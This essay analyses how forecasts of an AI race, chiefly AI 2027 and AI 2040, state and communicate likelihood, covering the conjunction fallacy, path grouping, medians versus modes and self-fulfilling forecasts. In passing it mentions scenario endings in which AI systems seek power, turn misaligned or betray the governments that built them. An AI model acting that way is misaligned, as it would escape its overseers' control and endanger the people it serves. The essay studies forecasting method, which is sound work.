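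The strongest evidence for racing comes from the period between Amodei's two essays, when Google released Gemini 4 Argon, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about 11 weeks of his call to slow down. Anthropic's refusal to adopt the longer waiting period on its own also fits a race, as does Washington's decision to tighten chip controls while negotiating with Beijing.

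The letter, the accord and the US–China dialogue fit either view. They could be the first steps toward a verified slowdown, which would need public support, inspectors and a way for the two governments to talk. But they also require so little that people with no intention of slowing down could support them. Whether they lead to anything will become clearer when Congress considers a bill with a compulsory waiting period, because the companies will then have to support or oppose a specific limit on their own research.

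Even the two delays don't show that the companies have left the path that *AI 2040* calls a full-speed race, since a delay of a few weeks may still count as nearly full speed. But if Anthropic is the leader and its delay really sets it back six weeks, it has already given up more than the month of its lead that Plan C requires, although Plan C concerns the later period when AI takes over research. The events of 2026 have therefore made it harder to believe that warnings change nothing, but the changes so far amount to weeks, and the race forecasts require only that warnings not change much.

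## What it means to call one path the most likely

After the Hugging Face break-in, Lawfare's host reported Kokotajlo's revised odds as 20 percent for a full-speed race (Plan D) and 18 percent for a verified slowdown (Plan A). When two paths are that close, which one ranks higher depends partly on how the forecaster divided the possible futures into paths. It can also depend on how much detail each path contains and how its author arrived at it.

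### What detail costs

Suppose a path consists of three events: the leading company carries on despite a warning, the government doesn't step in, and talks with China fail. If each event has a 70 percent chance, given the events before it, the chance of the whole path is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent.

A path can be the most likely one even if it probably won't happen. Three forks make eight paths, and if the odds are 70 to 30 at every fork, the most likely path has a probability of about 34 percent, while the next most likely have less than 15 percent each. With ten such forks, the most likely path has less than 3 percent.

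On AXRP, Lifland gave an example of how much a single detail can lower a scenario's probability. The *AI 2027* team thought misalignment was the most likely outcome, but to write the story they had to give the AI particular goals. They wrote down several hypotheses and chose the one they found most likely, in which the AIs come to value things that help with almost any goal, such as power, for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this hypothesis "maybe 10% or 20%". A reader who thinks it is probably wrong therefore agrees with the team, and may still accept their broader claim that misalignment is the most likely outcome.

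But detail often makes a story feel more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy in a 1983 paper. They described a woman named Linda who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination, then asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

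Experts made the same mistake about world events. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for a suspension and 0.47 percent for an invasion followed by a suspension. The invasion made a suspension easier to imagine by giving a reason for it, but it also excluded every future in which relations broke down for another reason.

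Race scenarios contain many such reasons. In *AI 2027*, a theft explains why China is close behind, and China's closeness explains the committee's vote. Each link makes the next easier to believe but lowers the probability of the whole chain. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote in their launch post for *AI 2040* that they meant both scenarios to work things out step by step, without relying on abstractions such as doom or utopia. Working through the steps is the genre's main advantage because it helps expose flaws in a plan, but it also makes the finished story less likely than the abstraction it replaces.

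A forecaster can make a prediction more likely to be true by making it broader. The introduction to *AI 2040* describes the prediction of *AI 2027* as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". That wording covers the race ending, in which nearly everyone dies, and arguably the slowdown ending, in which the United States effectively controls a world government. A claim that covers both endings must be at least as likely as either story.

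### Choosing the likeliest next step

Taking the best guess at each point, as the *AI 2027* team did, doesn't always lead to the most likely path overall.

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the leading company races and a 40 percent chance that it slows down. If it races, three results are equally likely: the AIs take over, a war breaks out, or one person ends up in control. Each of these paths therefore has a probability of 20 percent. If the company slows down, only one result is possible, so that path has a probability of 40 percent. A writer who takes the most likely step at the first fork will choose the race and end on a path with a probability of 20 percent, half that of the slowdown path.

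In this example, the company will probably race, but the most likely complete story is one in which it slows down. A writer could avoid the mistake by following every path to its end before choosing one, but this soon becomes impossible, because twenty forks with two branches each make more than a million paths.

The *AI 2027* team partly protected itself against wrong turns by throwing away finished drafts and starting again, though a new draft written by the same method can take the same wrong turn. Some parts also became hard to change. Lifland told AXRP that the team could easily adjust the figures for computing power late in the process, but moving the intelligence explosion to 2028 or 2029, or making it twice as fast or slow, would have taken a lot of work, so they made few changes of that kind. The dates in the finished story therefore partly reflect the team's best guess when it began.

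Working backward from an ending can at best find the most likely route to it, and doesn't show that the ending itself is likely. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, whose author has published a book of hypothetical scenarios, argues that speculative writing is done this way, starting from an apocalyptic ending. Kokotajlo's method at least lets the ending depend on the steps before it.

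### What happens to surprises

Step-by-step writing can also go wrong even when it finds the most likely path. In Lifland's example of an event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the path without the event for two years has a probability of about 48 percent. A path on which the event happens once, in a named month, has a probability of only about 1.5 percent. A writer who leaves the event out has therefore found the most likely path, by a factor of more than 30, but is still probably wrong about whether the event happens. With five unrelated events of this kind, the chance that none happens in two years drops below 3 percent.

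Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have "sampled" more crazy events. Sampling means letting chance decide at each step, so that a 3 percent event happens in 3 percent of drafts. One draft written this way would be fairly arbitrary, but a hundred would show how often the race continued. But he also saw that critics can point to any strange event the writer includes and say, correctly, that it probably won't happen.

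Defending *AI 2040* on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a scenario without any unlikely events is even more unlikely. He is right that a future without surprises is unlikely when many are possible, but that doesn't make any particular surprise likely. Marius Hobbhahn, whom he quotes, first thought that in Plan A "too many low probability things have to go right". Hobbhahn then decided that this only showed how hard the problem was, and that the plan was the best available. He may be right about the plan, but his first reaction was sound as a forecast, because Plan A needs particular unlikely events, such as the Chinese government accepting an American offer, while a race can continue without them.

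Leaving surprises out of a forecast may favor the race scenario, because a race is what happens if nothing interrupts it. Some surprises would intensify a race, as a crisis over Taiwan might, but others would give governments a reason to stop. The Hugging Face break-in was unlikely in any given month, yet it led Kokotajlo to cut his odds of a full-speed race by a third.

Planners can suffer for ignoring such events. Kokotajlo told Lawfare about a war game that Japanese commanders held before the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which the officer playing the Americans had a fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The commanders dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans didn't know they were coming. The Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle. Even if that assumption had been the best guess, the commanders still needed a plan in case it was wrong.

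### Where one path ends and another begins

Kokotajlo's August odds put Plan D two points ahead of Plan A, but Plan D includes both races between private companies and races run by a single national project. If he counted these separately and thought them equally likely, each would have 10 percent and Plan A would come first, even though his views hadn't changed.

Merging paths has the opposite effect. In July, the lowest odds that any of the five forecasters gave to sabotage, domestic regulation and a company burning its lead added up to 26 percent. If Kokotajlo's own odds for those three haven't fallen since, he now gives the paths without a deal at least 46 percent in total, against 18 percent for Plan A. It would then be accurate to report both that he considers Plan A likelier than either kind of full-speed race and that he considers competition without a deal more than twice as likely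 as Plan A.

The second comparison isn't quite fair to deals, because it merges the paths on only one side. A shutdown would also require a deal, and Kokotajlo said on Lawfare that the chart shows two of a whole range of possible agreements. He also said that the chart treats different kinds of delay as the same thing. A government might limit the speed of AI progress directly, or impose a safety rule that slows companies as a side effect.

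The best-known result of *AI 2040* is that all five forecasters judged the race the most likely path, but splitting Plan C in two may have affected that result. The forecasters gave separate odds for a slowdown by a company (C) and a slowdown through domestic regulation (C+), which the chart treats as a single plan. According to Hamamoto, the highest estimate for C+ was 25 percent, and every forecaster gave C at least 10 percent. The forecaster who gave C+ 25 percent therefore gave the two combined at least 35 percent.

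Four of the five gave the race between 25 and 30 percent, so any of them who gave a modest slowdown 35 percent would consider it more likely than the race. Larsen, the fifth, gave the race 50 percent. He could be the person who gave C+ 25 percent only if he gave nearly the lowest odds to everything else, because 50, 25 and the minimum figures for C, B and A add up to 96. So at least one of the five quite likely considers a modest slowdown more likely than a full-speed race, although all of them rank the race first in the published list.

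How to group Plan C depends on the question. A safety team that wants to know whether its company will give it an extra month should separate C from D, while a diplomat may care only whether there will be a deal. Forecasters should choose the groups before giving any odds, because otherwise they can too easily split the paths they dislike and merge the ones they want to emphasize.

### Multiplying a path out of existence

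Adding detail to a forecast lowers its probability, but a skeptic can take this too far. Almost any event will look nearly impossible if someone divides it into enough steps and multiplies their probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver arrived at that figure by giving Trump an even chance at each of six stages.

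Critics made the same complaint about *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a 2023 essay by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders. The essay lists ten things that have to go right for AI to do nearly all human work at a competitive cost by 2043. Five are developments, including better algorithms, cheap robots and a huge expansion of chip production, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of getting all five at about 1 percent. The other five are derailments to avoid, such as wars, pandemics and strict regulation. They estimate a 38 percent chance of avoiding them all, which brings the overall probability to 0.4 percent.

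One objection was that the steps are related. For example, if the world produces far more chips, running AI will probably get cheaper too, so multiplying separate estimates for the two gives too low a result. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that their estimates were conditional. They gave chip production 46 percent assuming the earlier steps had succeeded, and would have given it much less otherwise. This is a good answer in principle, since multiplying conditional probabilities gives the right result however closely the steps are related.

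It is hard to keep imagining the world that the earlier steps would have created. A critic pointed out that a 30 percent chance of derailment by war was reasonable if most chips still came from Taiwan, but not if chip production was already expanding massively. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this a great criticism and agreed that they might have relied too much on where chips are made today.

The same critic noticed that the essay allowed for events that could derail AI progress but not for events that could put it back on track. He added three of these, such as an unexpected economic boom, and gave each a 5 percent chance, which raised the result from 0.4 to about 14 percent. Even at 1 percent each, they would have raised it to about 3 percent.

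Multiplying the probabilities of the steps does work when every step is necessary and each estimate takes account of the earlier ones. Another commenter observed that businesses use the method successfully to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and that Yudkowsky had based his case for the fallacy on only two examples.

Both conditions matter for a race. Suppose each of the three steps in the earlier story has a 70 percent chance, without assuming the others happen. The chance of all three could then be as low as 10 percent, if no two steps ever fail together, or as high as 70 percent, if the steps always happen together. It is probably toward the upper end, because a government that thinks the danger is small will ignore a warning, oppose regulation and refuse a deal, so seeing it do one of these makes the others more likely. If the first step raises the chance of the second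 to 85 percent, and the two together raise the chance of the third to 90 percent, the path has a probability of 54 percent, compared with 34 percent if the steps were independent.

There are also many ways for a race to resume. A company might pause and then start again when a rival catches up, or a deal might collapse after two years. Someone who counts only the path where nobody slows down will underestimate the chance that a race eventually leads to superintelligence.

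### Krier's objection to scenarios

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, made similar criticisms of *AI 2040* soon after it came out. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (July 2026), the AI Futures Project's reply, quotes him at length. He dislikes scenarios because they fix certain assumptions early, so readers have to argue within the paths on offer. He thinks it isn't hard to design one that subtly favors a particular outcome, and that the detail can create a false sense of coherence. He also compares the economics of *AI 2040* to "a highly leveraged bet", because the scenario stacks several disputed assumptions and then recommends drastic policies based on them.

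The AI Futures Project replied that favoring an outcome is very difficult. While writing *AI 2040*, its team often had ideas that sounded good but turned out to conflict with another part of the story. They agreed that Plan A would never happen exactly as written, and compared it to the plans for the Normandy landings, which soon diverged from events but were still indispensable. They conceded that the scenario mixes predictions with recommendations more than they would like, but argued that most AI policy papers are worse because they avoid making any real claims about the future.

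This is a fair defense of writing scenarios, but it only partly answers Krier. Checking for contradictions removes impossible stories, and many different stories can pass. A consistent story can still be improbable, and its consistency helps make it persuasive.

Krier's point about stacked assumptions is harder to settle because it depends on how closely the assumptions are related. In the discussion below the reply, an *AI 2040* author wrote that the central disagreement was whether superintelligence is real, and that almost everything else followed from that. A commenter who expects superintelligence objected that people can expect it without expecting AI to spread through the economy extremely fast or produce explosive growth. Suppose there are four such assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 13 percent,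 and Krier is right to call them a risky bet. If they all follow from the same belief about AI, the chance is close to 60 percent. The commenter seems right that the assumptions are partly separate, since a very capable AI might still need years to build factories.

The reply also illustrates Krier's point about having to argue within the paths on offer. He recommends letting societies muddle through by trial and error, with precautions for a few risks such as engineered diseases. The AI Futures Project says this would in practice be something like Plan D. But the supplement defines Plan D as a race through an intelligence explosion, and Krier thinks superintelligence is unlikely to arrive in a sudden, uncontrollable leap. He might agree that companies will keep competing and still deny that this is Plan D. A future with competition but no explosion needs its own path, or at least a clear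 place under "Other".

Two days after publishing its reply to Krier, the AI Futures Project decided the reply was too combative. It softened the tone and withdrew two of its accusations that Krier had misrepresented the plan, according to the revised *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. One *AI 2040* author still considered the Krier statements behind those two accusations misleading, but less clearly so than the rest.

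### Making the claim checkable

The claim that a race is the most likely path can't be right or wrong until the forecaster has said what the other paths are. The list has to cover every possibility, including a catch-all for paths nobody thought of, and each future has to belong to exactly one path. *AI 2040* partly meets these requirements by setting thresholds, such as that a company must give up a month of its lead under Plan C.

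The forecaster also has to specify the time the forecast applies to, because the path can change. Some of the project's tabletop exercises begin as a full-speed race and end with most of the world's data centers switched off. In such a game, the path the United States is on six months after AI takes over coding might differ from the one it is on two years after. If AI never takes over coding, forecasts for those times can't be judged, so the forecaster should also say how likely it is that this never happens.

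Each path then needs a probability and the date of that estimate. A ranking alone does not show the difference between Larsen, who gave the race an even chance, and Lifland, who ranked it first at 25 percent. An undated ranking is just as misleading, because Kokotajlo's odds changed within a month.

Even a forecast that meets all these conditions is hard to test, because the world will take only one path. In July, Larsen gave the race a 50 percent chance and Kokotajlo gave it 30 percent. The result will favor Larsen's forecast by 5 to 3 if the race happens, and Kokotajlo's by 7 to 5 if it doesn't. Neither result would be strong evidence that one of them is the better forecaster.

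We can learn more from smaller questions that are answered sooner. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project asked people to predict the year's benchmark scores, company revenues, public opinion and how much AI would speed up research. Anyone can grade these predictions at the end of the year, but most of them concern the technology. Testing a forecast about racing requires questions about restraint, such as whether a second company will adopt a waiting period like Anthropic's by the end of 2027 without a law requiring it.

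Such a question is useful only if people who expect a race and people who expect restraint would give different probabilities of a yes. If the first group said 10 percent and the second said 40 percent, a yes would favor the second group's view by 4 to 1. That is stronger evidence than a race could provide for choosing between Larsen's and Kokotajlo's forecasts, and it would come while there was still time to act on it.

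## How forecasters present likelihood and how readers take it

Most readers of a scenario forecast never reach its definitions and probabilities. They read the story, or a news report about it, and judge how likely the scenario is from the wording they see. Forecasters of advanced AI have left their scenarios unranked, called one story a best guess, or published separate odds for each author, and readers can misinterpret any of these.

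### Scenarios without odds

The UK's Government Office for Science built its 2026 scenarios from six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, how widely access to it spreads, how secure it is, how far people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces and how well countries cooperate. By 2030, progress has slowed in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", where AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. Progress has continued in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", where AI matches most people at most tasks. It has accelerated in "Take-Off", where AI outperforms experts at almost everything.

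"Take-Off" is the only scenario whose summary mentions a race, in which developers neglect safety and misaligned systems pose severe risks. But the office also expects global competition, led by the United States and China, to continue, so competition is in the background of every scenario.

The office considers the likelihood of each scenario outside the scope of its work. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and calculating probabilities doesn't help. Odds would also be awkward because the scenarios aren't mutually exclusive. The future could mix several of them or move from one to another, so the percentages wouldn't have to add up to 100. The scenarios leave out any response the UK government might make.

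These are good reasons not to give each scenario a probability, but officials still have to decide how much to spend preparing for each one. Suppose a ministry can afford either retraining for displaced workers, which would help most in "Transformation Economy", or emergency powers over data centers, which would help most in "Take-Off". Its choice would depend on whether "Take-Off" had a 5 percent or a 50 percent chance of happening.

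The office does judge how likely individual trends are. It says AI systems will likely work more autonomously by 2030, and it expects a few large companies to keep dominating the frontier. This is reasonable, because a single trend is easier to judge than a whole scenario. But readers can use those judgments to rank the scenarios, for example by rating "Open Frontier" as less likely.

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors, cut them to nine, and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 possible sets of answers. It discarded the sets it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types of future. It then turned these into the five scenarios in *The future of AI*.

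One of the nine questions is whether the strategic rivalry between the United States and China has escalated. The answer is yes only if both governments have launched big projects to outpace each other, such as investing more than $10 billion or nationalizing companies. If private companies compete and their governments only tolerate it, the answer is no, although *AI 2040* could call the same future a full-speed race.

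The Centre for Future Generations discarded every future with an arms race but no automated AI research because it considered them unlikely. It thought AI would probably not become a national security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. This is debatable, since governments once raced to build battleships even though battleships couldn't help design better ones. The centre also left out futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse, but it explained that it did so because they mattered less for policy, not because they were unlikely. Someone who reads only the five finished stories can't tell whether a missing future was left out because it was unlikely or because it mattered less for policy.

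*The future of AI* says that its authors chose the five stories to be thought-provoking and diverse as well as plausible, but it still ranks futures by likelihood to some extent. One of its main conclusions is that futures without disruption are unlikely, and it says there is no business-as-usual scenario.

### What readers do with an unranked set

The Centre for Future Generations says it modelled its scenarios partly on recent energy scenarios from the oil company Shell and on the socioeconomic pathways used in climate research. Both belong to a tradition of describing several futures without saying which is most likely.

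Shell made this kind of planning famous in the early 1970s. Pierre Wack, who led the work, described it in two 1985 articles for the *Harvard Business Review*. Shell's managers expected the oil business to keep growing smoothly. Wack's team asked what this would require and found that three very unlikely things would have to happen at once, so it called this future the three-miracle scenario. The 1973 oil shock soon proved the managers wrong. Wack's team made a judgment about likelihood when it told managers that the future they were counting on was close to impossible, even though it did not say which future was most likely.

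In *The Art of the Long View* (1991), Peter Schwartz, who ran scenario planning at Shell, advised against attaching probabilities to scenarios because managers would then take only the most probable one seriously. He also advised against presenting three scenarios, because people take the middle one for the forecast. The UK government has five scenarios, but it sorts them into three groups by whether progress slows, continues or takes off, so a busy official could easily treat "continues" as the forecast.

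In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published emissions scenarios without probabilities. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the next year that users would have to guess the probabilities themselves, and would probably guess worse than the experts.

Something similar happened with a later pathway, RCP8.5, the highest of four chosen by researchers to cover a wide range of greenhouse gas concentrations. Many studies presented it as "business as usual", partly because it assumed no new climate policy. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized this in a 2020 *Nature* commentary, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. They wrote that the pathway was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future and that reaching it would generally require the world to burn five times as much coal by 2100. It would lead to nearly 5°C of warming, compared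 with about 3°C under existing policies. They asked researchers to label it clearly as an unlikely worst case.

Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues disagreed with Hausfather and Peters in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* later that year. They found that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 percent of RCP8.5, and argued that it was still the best match up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters were mainly concerned with 2100, so both sides could be partly right. The pathways had no probabilities attached, but researchers ranked them by likelihood anyway, and after about a decade of using RCP8.5 they still disagreed about how likely it was.

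Plan D, the default path in *AI 2040*, is similar to "business as usual" in climate scenarios. A default is only a starting point for comparing policies, and it may not be the most likely outcome if governments often act. Similarly, a climate pathway that assumes no new policy stops being a good forecast once countries adopt new policies.

### A year in the title

*AI 2027* presents its story as a best guess, says its goal is predictive accuracy, and offers prizes for alternative scenarios. Most of its numerical forecasts are in supplements. Six weeks after it came out, the New York Times published an interview with Kokotajlo under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination" (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*).

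People can interpret "best guess" very differently. Even forecasters who agree on a phrase, and who have more to go on than their readers, can mean different odds by it. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, later asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

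In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note explaining that 2027 had been its authors' most likely year, not their median, but the confusion continued. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which objects to articles in the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and other outlets. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Some of the articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Some compared the old most likely year with a new median, and some attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the project's website had calculated from Lifland's assumptions.

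Confusing the mode with the median can make a change in a forecast look much bigger than it was. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Lifland's median for AGI moved three and a half years, from about mid-2031 to the start of 2035. A journalist who mistook the earlier mode, mid-2027, for the earlier median would report a shift of seven and a half years. The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

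The website's date came from a third kind of number, the model's result when every assumption is set to its median. This can differ a lot from the median of the whole forecast. Suppose AI has to get past two obstacles, one after the other, and each has a 60 percent chance of taking one year and a 40 percent chance of taking ten. The median for each obstacle is one year, so adding the medians gives two years. But the chance of getting past both in two years is only 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6). The most likely result is that one obstacle is quick and the other slow, and the true median is 11 years. A story in which every step takes its median time can be too fast for the same reason.

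### How the medians moved

The AI Futures Project's past forecasts, up to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), show how far apart the two forecasters have been on when AGI will arrive. AGI here means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
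| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo has changed his median forecast for the arrival of AGI by only a few years since late 2020, while Lifland brought his forward by almost three decades and then pushed it back a little. In April 2025 Lifland thought there was an even chance that AGI would arrive after 2031, four years later than the title date of AI 2027, the scenario he co-wrote. News reports about "the AI 2027 forecast" rarely mention such differences.

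In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier because AI had improved at programming faster than the project expected, and in August it moved them slightly earlier again. METR then published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Within a week, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) changed the dates by much more. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

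The update reports that all its authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. An author's median is before 2028 at 65 percent, but in 2028 or later at 35 percent. Since 2027 could still be the most likely year in both cases, readers could easily repeat the mistake they made with *AI 2027*.

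Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, reports the range correctly but then shortens it to "they predict superintelligence in 2027." That overstates the view of an author who gave 35 percent. Tadepalli's objection doesn't depend on this summary. He argues that METR measured only how much AI had sped up AI research, and that this doesn't show automated researchers would soon produce AI that is better than experts at everything else.

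Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduces a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, another AI researcher. Kokotajlo gives a chance of over 50 percent that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gives around 20 percent. Patel then writes that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year." Kokotajlo may well expect this, but it doesn't follow from his odds, which also cover 2028.

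### The missing condition

Readers of these dates also tend to leave out the assumption that matters most for a race. In its August update, the AI Futures Project admitted it hadn't been clear about whether it was forecasting when AI would actually arrive or when it would arrive if only technical difficulty slowed it. Its supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns, but some authors had explicitly assumed there would be none. Since August, all the forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

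The chance of an outcome if AI development runs at full speed can differ greatly from its overall chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 60 percent chance of overtaking the best experts by the end of 2027 at full speed, and a 10 percent chance if companies or governments deliberately slow it down. If there is a 70 percent chance that nobody slows it down, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45 percent. A forecaster could then correctly say both "probably by the end of 2027, at full speed" and "probably not by the end of 2027".

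An early date is therefore no evidence that the race will continue, because the forecast is conditional on the race continuing. Lifland and colleagues mention this condition near the top of their November update, but in its full title they write that the intelligence explosion looks like it "Will Happen in 2027 After All". Anyone who sees only the title will probably assume that they don't expect anybody to slow down. In the post itself, they call for an industry-wide pause.

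### Odds in a supplement

*AI 2040* gives better information about likelihood than either *AI 2027* or the unranked sets, because it publishes each author's odds. But the odds are in *Comparing Possible Plans*, one of 17 supplements linked from the top of its main page, rather than in the story itself.

The story in *AI 2040* follows Plan A, which the authors gave a 3 to 15 percent chance. The introduction explains that it is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction" and that only the effects of the plan are predictions. The short description that search engines and social media can show describes it as "a detailed forecast and recommendation". This is accurate, but someone who sees only the preview can't tell which part is the forecast. Someone who knew only the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* could also think the team had pushed its forecast back by 13 years, but the later date depends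 on a treaty that the authors don't expect.

Many readers understood this. Rodriguez and Cox introduced the scenario as what Kokotajlo's team thinks "should happen instead". But Marius Hobbhahn at first treated it as a forecast, reacting that too many unlikely things had to go right.

Axios correctly described *AI 2040* as a prescription, but it also reported the researchers as saying that people can't stave off superintelligence and can only slow it down. That claim isn't in the scenario. The researchers argue against a shutdown (Plan S), but they consider one possible enough to include in their forecast. Axios mistook their policy preference for a statement about what is inevitable.

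Putting the odds next to the branches would prevent some of these mistakes but make the story less absorbing. More people would also repeat the numbers without their definitions, which is how Lifland's estimate of a 42 percent chance of a great future under Plan A was briefly mistaken for the whole team's estimate of the chance that the plan would work.

### Whether forecasting a race helps to cause one

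Saffron Huang, who works on the societal impacts of AI, objected to *AI 2027* soon after it came out. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she argues that *AI 2027* emphasizes its authors' forecasting credentials and aims for accuracy, which makes the events seem basically inevitable to people who haven't thought much about AI. The scenario does state its authors' hope that the events won't happen, but in a footnote, and it doesn't point out where somebody could have changed the outcome. A friend of Huang's who works in AI safety found it depressing and discouraging.

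Hausfather and Peters similarly worried that overstating the likelihood of extreme warming in climate scenarios could make people defeatist, because the problem would seem out of control. Discouragement alone could help an AI race continue, since the race goes on unless someone interrupts it.

Huang's interviewer suggests a more direct way for a forecast to cause a race. Once officials believe that another country wants to escalate, they interpret whatever it does as escalation. Their response then gives the other country a new reason to escalate. She thinks the early Cold War spiraled partly this way.

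Whether a belief can have this effect depends on what the governments want. A forecast changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can matter in a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman describe. Suppose a government will hold back only if it is at least 60 percent sure that its rival will too. If it was 65 percent sure and a persuasive forecast lowers this to 55 percent, it will race. Huang's charge is therefore most serious if the optimists about restraint are right that neither country wants a race.

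*AI 2027* says that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". According to a footnote quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, its authors know that people sometimes present a recommendation as a prediction to make it come true, and they "emphatically are not doing this". Huang reports in Reboot that Kokotajlo told her online that the team didn't want a self-fulfilling prophecy but didn't expect to have that much influence. He also said that he planned to publish a positive vision later, which would make more sense once people understood where the world was heading by default, and that he preferred a broad public conversation to getting a few powerful people to pull strings.

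Huang answered that Kokotajlo probably underrated his own influence, and asked why the team hadn't waited to publish the forecast and the recommendations together. The recommendations came 15 months later, in *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo's defense mainly addresses the team's intentions, but Huang is concerned with the forecast's effect on readers. If the race was already under way, though, waiting would have given readers 15 months less warning.

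In *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a reply to comments on an earlier critique, a blogger who writes as SE Gyges argues that people have taken *AI 2027* as a cautionary tale about losing to China because the contest with a Chinese company drives most of the plot. He adds that American AI is the only AI in the story that might be aligned, so keeping AI safe and beating China look like the same goal. A commenter objected that what matters in the forecast is whether the first superintelligence is aligned, not who builds it. SE Gyges answered that, if so, the arms race shouldn't have been the main conflict.

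The race ending, in which the American and Chinese AIs both betray their countries, is a strong argument that nobody wins the race. But a reader who was already worried about China could find the slowdown ending rather encouraging, because the United States comes out on top.

The best-known case of a policymaker reading *AI 2027* is Vice President JD Vance, who mentioned it in an interview with Ross Douthat. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because if China didn't pause too, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027*). SE Gyges takes this as proof that the scenario failed to make officials seriously consider a pause. A commenter thought that getting the vice president to treat a pause as even conceivable was an immensely good result for a single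 piece of writing, given that Washington had been competing with China for more than a decade.

Without knowing what Vance thought before he read the scenario, nobody can tell whether it made him more willing to race, made him less willing, or had no effect. His answer closely resembles what OpenBrain's executives tell the committee, but people had been using this argument against pausing long before April 2025, and Aschenbrenner had urged the United States to win the race a year earlier.

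Kokotajlo's claim to have little influence has since become harder to accept. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project reports that he testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, the day after Trump and six companies signed their accord. His testimony shows that officials listen to him, but not that they follow his recommendations.

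*AI 2027* has the Chinese government start to nationalize AI research in mid-2026, in a chapter called "China Wakes Up". In August the AI Futures Project wrote that this did not seem to have happened, while noting that its authors weren't experts on China. This is weak evidence that the forecast was not self-fulfilling, since we would expect to see a national project if it had frightened Beijing into racing. But a forecast could also intensify the race between American companies, and that effect would be much harder to separate from their ordinary competition.

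Richard Ngo's complaint that *AI 2040* starts from a race with China is a milder form of the same worry. Kokotajlo now seems to accept part of it. Patel reports that Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that people who think a global treaty will be necessary should stop antagonizing China, though they disagree about how soon one would be needed.

Forecasters can reduce the danger without hiding what they think by saying what their odds depend on. If a government reads only that there is a 50 percent chance of a race, it will naturally prepare for one. If it also reads that the chance would fall to 20 percent once both sides allowed inspections (again, invented numbers), it has a reason to look into inspections. *AI 2040* partly does this by estimating how each plan would turn out, but it doesn't estimate how much a particular law, accident or offer from Beijing would change the odds of a race.
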